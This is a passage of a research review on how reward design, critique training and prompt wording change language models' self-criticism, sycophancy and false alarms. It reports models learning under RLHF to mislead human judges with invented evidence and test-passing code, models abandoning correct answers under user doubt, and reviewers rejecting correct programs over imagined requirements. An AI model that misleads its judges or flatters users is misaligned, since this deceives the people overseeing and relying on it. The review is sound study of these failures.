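|---|---|---|
| Proof is complete | 1.00 | 0.76 |
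| Proof is fatally flawed | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The writer loses 0.24 for calling a good proof flawed and the same amount for approving a bad one. If a proof can only be good or bad, the writer should call its proof flawed only when it is more likely to be bad than good. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the writer to judge its own proofs too leniently or too harshly. After training, the writer usually identified real problems in the proofs it couldn't complete. Shao and colleagues did not test whether it would have judged the same proofs differently if they had come from another model.

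### Rewarding criticism that helps

A critic can reach the right verdict without helping the solver much. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to judge solutions to mathematics problems, first by having them imitate a stronger model. This raised one critic's accuracy on a difficult competition from 52% to 81%. But when the solver used the critiques to revise its rejected answers, its success rate rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. In many critiques, the critic reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning or gave only vague advice.

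The critic was then trained by reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict, whether it approved or rejected the solution. If it correctly rejected a wrong solution, the solver revised the solution eight times using the critique, and the critic also earned the share of revisions that were correct. Critics first trained with the verdict reward alone raised the solver's success rate to 18.5%. The same amount of further training raised it to 21.2% with the two-part reward and to 19.6% with the verdict reward alone.

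The second part of the reward makes the critic slightly readier to reject a solution. If $h$ is the share of revisions that succeed, a correct rejection earns $1 + h$, a correct approval earns 1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. The bar for rejecting a solution is therefore

$$p > \frac{1}{2+h}$$

If half of the revisions succeed, the threshold is 40% instead of 50%. This is still far above 9%, so the reward gives the critic little reason to reject most solutions.

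Tang and colleagues also balanced the training examples, keeping at most one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so a critic that rejected everything would have been wrong about half the time. Because the critic and the solver started from the same model, this balance may have kept the critic from associating writing like its own with mistakes, although that wasn't its purpose.

### Penalising a model for giving up a correct answer

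In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for how they responded to criticism. The model answered a science question and then received feedback that disagreed with the answer, agreed with it or only asked for it to be checked. The feedback contained no hints about the solution and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The model then answered again, and its reward depended on both answers.

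The table gives the rewards and the share of questions with each outcome, averaged over three science tests, for Qwen3.5-9B. The full system adds a separate model that reads the exchange and chooses the final answer.

| First answer → second answer | Reward | Before training | After training with these rewards | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 | 2.8% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
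| Right → right | +0.6 | 42.6% | 44.9% | 42.1% |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 | 51.9% | 45.3% | 39.8% |

Training with these rewards made the model correct more of its mistakes and abandon fewer of its correct answers. The separate model increased both kinds of change, so the full system abandoned correct answers more often than the untrained model did. Xu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the correctness of the second answer, which raised corrections to 3.9% and abandoned correct answers to 3.7%, so the two nearly cancelled out.

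These rewards make the model hold on to its answer unless it has fairly strong doubts. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is wrong and $h$ the probability that changing a wrong answer makes it right. Assuming that changing a right answer always makes it wrong, a change pays if

$$p > \frac{1.6}{1.6 + 1.1h}$$

If $h$ is 0.5, the bar is 74%. It would be 67% if only the second answer counted.

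Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower the threshold for changing an answer to 70%. When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty this way, the model abandoned more correct answers, as the formula predicts, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones. Too large a penalty can apparently make a model worse at fixing its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues call every change from a right answer to a wrong one "sycophancy", even when the feedback was neutral. Some of these changes could come from a habit of distrusting the model's own answers, which the reward they used would discourage. But their models never had to reconsider another model's answer, so the results don't show whether any such habit was specific to the models' own answers.

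### With and without a reward for self-criticism

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) comes closest to comparing matched copies of a model, which could reveal what critique training does. Its model solves mathematics problems and comments on its own steps as it goes. The researchers compared a version trained only to imitate examples, one also trained by reinforcement learning to give correct, properly formatted answers, and one that was additionally rewarded for accurate criticism.

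The version trained only to imitate examples called 4% of its solutions wrong, although about 29% were. With all the rewards, the model called 21% of its solutions wrong, which was still fewer than it should have. Some of this change may have come from reinforcement learning for correct answers, which helped a little by itself, but the version without a critique reward recognised only about a fifth of its wrong solutions. The critique reward also raised the share of faulty steps that the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, with GPT-5-mini deciding which steps were faulty.

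This result counts against the idea that rewarding a model for criticising its own work automatically makes it too harsh. But the reward was for accurate criticism, and rewarding every reported fault might have had a different effect. The experiment also didn't test how the model would judge the same solutions if they were presented as someone else's, or how well it could argue for and against them.

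### Could RLHF teach models to defend their answers?

Ordinary RLHF might have the opposite effect to critique training. If people reward answers that look right, a model can get more reward by being right or by arguing better for whatever it has said. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

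| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more accurate than before training. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote for them, even when they failed the full set.

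The support gap may have grown, since the model became better at making a case for answers it had given. But Wen and colleagues never asked it to argue for the other answer. If RLHF made it equally good at that, the gap would not have changed.

The training also had a serious problem. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. So the model being trained usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers. In their reruns with the original code, the trained model settled on one option,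 A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version that used general human preferences, this time with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was not much better than chance, so the full stories account for much of the improvement. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts.

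The failed replication covers only one of the three settings. Nobody retrained the programming model, although the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Fluri and colleagues also had no human judges. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and those answers may have been more convincing than before. They don't dispute that RLHF could teach models to mislead people. The original results are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can find out the truth than of what RLHF normally does.

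People do favour some of the same qualities in real preference data. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label the replies in their preference data for 23 features, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's beliefs were among those that most raised a reply's chance of being chosen. People also favoured truthful replies, so they weren't simply choosing persuasion over accuracy.

In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a brief correction without reasons 95% of the time. The brief correction was unhelpful, which makes this result less alarming. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still chose the false reply 45% of the time.

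A model trained on such preferences might learn to argue convincingly for its own answers, but it might also learn to drop them as soon as the user disagrees. When the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an early model trained with human feedback, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. This is easy to mistake for harsh self-criticism. Sharma and colleagues also found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

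## How often models find fault with correct answers

Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made after a user expressed doubt. Models also object to correct answers that nobody has challenged. An experimenter has to know how often a model wrongly criticises answers from any source before concluding that it is too harsh on its own.

### Why counting criticisms isn't enough

If a model criticises 20 of the town's 100 cost estimates, that count doesn't show how many of the 20 contain real errors. The count also depends on how many errors the prompt suggests there are. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short essay passages with three to seven language errors each. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average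 when the prompt gave the higher number, while the two Gemini models' counts hardly changed. For one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first reported only one, which was real. When the prompt gave the number as six, it reported that error again and added five unsupported ones, four of them about spaces that didn't exist.

Two rates are more informative than a count. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers a critic calls wrong, and the catch rate is the share of wrong answers it calls wrong. The table shows both rates for a hypothetical critic before and after training, judging 100 estimates, 20 of which contain an error.

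| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty estimates criticised | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound estimates criticised | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |

Before training, the critic objected to 20 estimates, the same number as were faulty, but eight of its objections were wrong. Training raised both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate.

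Did it get better at telling good estimates from bad ones, or just readier to object? Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Let $H$ be the catch rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, and let $z$ convert a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

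A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a lower bar for objecting. In the example, $d'$ is 1.53 both before and after training, while $c$ falls from 0.51 to −0.51. The critic learned nothing about estimates and only lowered its bar. (The formulas assume that the critic's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad estimates, which is rarely exactly true.)

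### Code reviewers that rejected correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks from three standard collections. Each task came with one correct program and one buggy one. Each model received a task and a program and, without running the program, judged whether it met the requirements. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and a third required an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. The table gives the results on HumanEval, one of the three collections.

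| Model | False alarms: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Missed bugs: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
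| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

With the third prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and missed fewer bugs than with the first, which usually did more harm than good. On MBPP, the largest collection, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184 and caught at most 19 more buggy ones. Asking for an explanation alone had less consistent effects, and it made Mistral's model more lenient.

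The third prompt required the verdict first, so the explanation could not have changed it. The instruction to explain and repair the program probably affected the verdict instead. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them the model had rejected a program that the explanation described as fine.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons for 4,190 false alarms. Nearly half were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that would make it fail. Another 14% were claims that the program broke a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style were rare. Jin and Chen cut the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3% by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and overruling the model when the fix was unnecessary or harmful. However, this method relied partly on the tests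 supplied with the tasks, which a reviewer of new code may not have.

These models are now old, and the false alarms of newer ones may be of a different kind. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, published in November 2026, tested Claude 5.5 models on correct patches and on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. It reports that most false alarms concerned behaviour that the project's official fix also has. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, rightly or wrongly, 216 demonstrated the problem with a concrete input or command. Some of the false alarms may therefore be reasonable objections to the official fix as well.

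### False alarms in mathematics

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, measured how often models called step-by-step solutions wrong when people had verified them as correct. Without a reasoning stage, Qwen3.6-27B called 18.5% of them wrong, Qwen3.6-35B 23.2%, and Ministral 3 14B 69.1%. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through the solution before giving a verdict, lowered the rate to about 6% in both Qwen models (Ministral had no such option).

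One of the researchers also read 50 of Ministral's false alarms. In 41 the model was wrong, in eight a stricter reader might have agreed with it, and in one the solution probably did contain an error. In one of the 41, Ministral accepted that 5 trees × 6 lemons a year × 10 years makes 300, then rejected the step because of its units.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri criticise Jin and Chen's comparison because the longer prompts changed the format of the reply as well as its purpose. In their own experiment, they kept the format fixed and told the model that it would have to repair the solution, either in every case or only if it reported an error. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about 3 percentage points higher when the repair depended on finding an error. This fits Jin and Chen's result, although the effect is far smaller than GPT-4o's.

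### Does asking for errors produce them?

Yang tested the effect of wording most directly, by comparing "Does this text have errors?" with "This text has errors—find them". The second version significantly raised the number of reported errors in only two of the six models, by about 0.6 per passage. But every passage contained errors, so the test can't show what a model does when asked to find errors in a flawless text.

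Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested models on flawless solutions. Telling the models that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors, and that reviewers are criticised more for false alarms than for misses, lowered Ministral's false-alarm rate by 14 points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 4. Telling Qwen3.6-35B to be strict raised its rate by 12 points, but part of that rise may have had little to do with strictness, since merely restating the request raised the rate by 7. The rates of two Gemma models barely changed with any of these wordings.

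*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in models reviewing code that tests trading strategies on past data. When given an open-ended request for an audit, a DeepSeek model detected 35 of 48 flawed programs but also objected to 45 of 48 clean ones. With a narrower, closed prompt, it detected all 48 flawed programs and objected to 10 clean ones. With a "clean-aware" prompt, it again detected every flawed program and objected to no clean ones. Better wording can therefore improve detection and reduce false alarms at the same time, at least when the flaws are of known kinds.

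Prompting a model to look for one kind of flaw can make it criticise sound reasoning more often. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the model found many more omissions with a prompt that listed several types of reasoning error than with a generic one, without extra false alarms. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised their detection by another 11 points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the model worse at spotting other errors.

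Models also seem to have an internal level of strictness that can be adjusted. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes changing it by altering a model's internal activity, without retraining. Applying the same change to every case improved either the detection of errors or the acceptance of correct work but worsened the other, as would be expected if the change moved $c$ without improving $d'$.

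### Accepting their own wrong solutions

When models check solutions written by models, especially their own, they are more often too lenient than too harsh. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. The models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as larger and smaller versions of Llama 3), and those of unrelated models.

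The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or others in its family. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from unrelated models. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution from another model whose solutions generally resembled their own.

Lu and colleagues measured how useful this checking would be if a model kept trying until the checker accepted a solution:

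$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

If 70% of a model's solutions are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of those and 60% of the wrong ones, then 79% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 9 points. If the checker accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points. The measured gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked unrelated models' solutions. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they already check it while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

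Post-training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning, shifted both Qwen families towards leniency, as they accepted more of their own wrong solutions and rejected fewer of their correct ones. But it also raised Qwen3's problem-solving score by 35 points on average, so the remaining mistakes were presumably on harder problems and more difficult to spot. A model may also misunderstand a problem in the same way when solving and when checking, as GPT-5 may have done with its own failed programs. These results show that models are poor at catching their own mistakes, but not that they are lenient because the mistakes are their own.

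### Do the errors lean towards leniency or harshness?

Most other evidence suggests that models checking answers are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. At that odds ratio, a model that rejected 2% of right answers would accept about 53% of wrong ones.

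Jin and Chen's reviewers, by contrast, were much more likely to reject a correct program than to accept a buggy one. The type of error tested probably explains part of the difference. Many of the buggy programs were short, correct programs into which someone had inserted bugs, and the models caught nearly all of them. Mistakes in a model's own answer are probably harder for it to catch, because it already missed them when it wrote the answer.

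The correct programs that these reviewers rejected came with the tasks, so the models hadn't written them. The strongest evidence of harshness therefore comes from models reviewing other people's work, while much of the evidence of leniency comes from models reviewing their own. Reversed confirmation bias would predict the opposite, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this pattern to who wrote the work.

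### What critique training does to the two rates

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the reward can make a critic too harsh or too lenient. The critic, based on Qwen2.5-3B, commented on another model's solutions to school mathematics problems, which that model then revised. One reward gave the critic 1 point when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic aggressive. The critic helped the other model correct more wrong answers but did little to stop it from changing right answers to wrong ones.

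When the critic was instead rewarded whenever the final answer was right, it became so cautious that it encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone, even wrong ones. Under either reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues fixed this by first rewarding correct verdicts directly, then adding the reward for a right final answer. On a harder mathematics test, the share of correct verdicts rose from 66.5% before reinforcement learning to 82.8% after.

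In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the critique reward helped a model catch more of the faulty steps in its own solutions, but it also caused more false alarms. The table compares the versions trained by reinforcement learning with and without that reward, again based on GPT-5-mini's labels.

| | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps criticised | 11.1% | 23.1% |
| Steps that were wrong | 19.1% | 19.1% |
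| Catch rate | 31.6% | 57.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.1% | 14.9% |

The model criticised 23.1% of steps, when 19.1% were wrong, but about half of its criticisms were false alarms and it still missed 43% of the wrong steps. Calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, $d'$, which measures how well the model tells wrong steps from correct ones, rose only from 1.07 to 1.22, while $c$, which measures its reluctance to criticise, fell from 1.01 to 0.43. The reward therefore mainly made the model more willing to criticise.

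The 19.1% may also be too high. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5-mini labelled 19.2% of the steps wrong, but Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger judge, labelled only 10.1% wrong. The trained model criticised 24.3% of the steps. By Opus's labels, nearly three quarters of those criticisms were false alarms, compared with about half by GPT-5-mini's. The researchers trained only one small model with one random seed, so other models may respond differently.

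### Forecasts that contradicted their own reasoning

A few anecdotes suggest that a model can also be too sceptical of its own conclusions. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasts that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 made in a benchmark run by the forecasting company FutureSearch. One question asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

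Schwarz suggests that RLHF may discourage models from stating strong conclusions, but these cases can't show that. They come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, where events that seemed unlikely but happened are bound to be common. Another of his examples doesn't fit the pattern, because the agent gave an 85% chance to a fall in the Argentine peso that didn't happen. And nobody tested whether the agent would trust the same calculation more if it were presented as someone else's work.

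### Separating the request from the training

A high false-alarm rate after critique training could come from the training or from a prompt that asks for errors. To separate them, an experimenter can give a neutral prompt and a fault-finding prompt to two copies of a model, only one of which has had critique training. Both copies check the same mixture of correct and incorrect answers. The false-alarm rates might look like this:

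| | "Is this estimate correct?" | "Find the errors in this estimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Control copy | 10% | 35% |
| Critique-trained copy | 25% | 50% |

In this invented example, asking for faults raises both copies' rates by 25 points, and training raises the rate by 15 points with either prompt. If the trained copy had scored 10% and 60% instead, training would have made it more responsive to requests for errors but no harsher without such a request. The catch rates would show whether training had also improved its judgement.

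No published experiment appears to have varied both the training and the request. Jin and Chen changed only the request, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* compared different training with the same kind of request. The false alarms under Jin and Chen's simplest prompt may not be due to training, even though that prompt didn't ask for errors. The full prompt they print introduces the model as a senior engineer who specialises in code review, and if the simplest prompt did the same, this could have hinted that there were errors to find.

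Telling a model to write the best case against the roundabout also tells it to find fault. But the instruction is the same whoever proposed the roundabout, so it should have little influence on the ownership effect.
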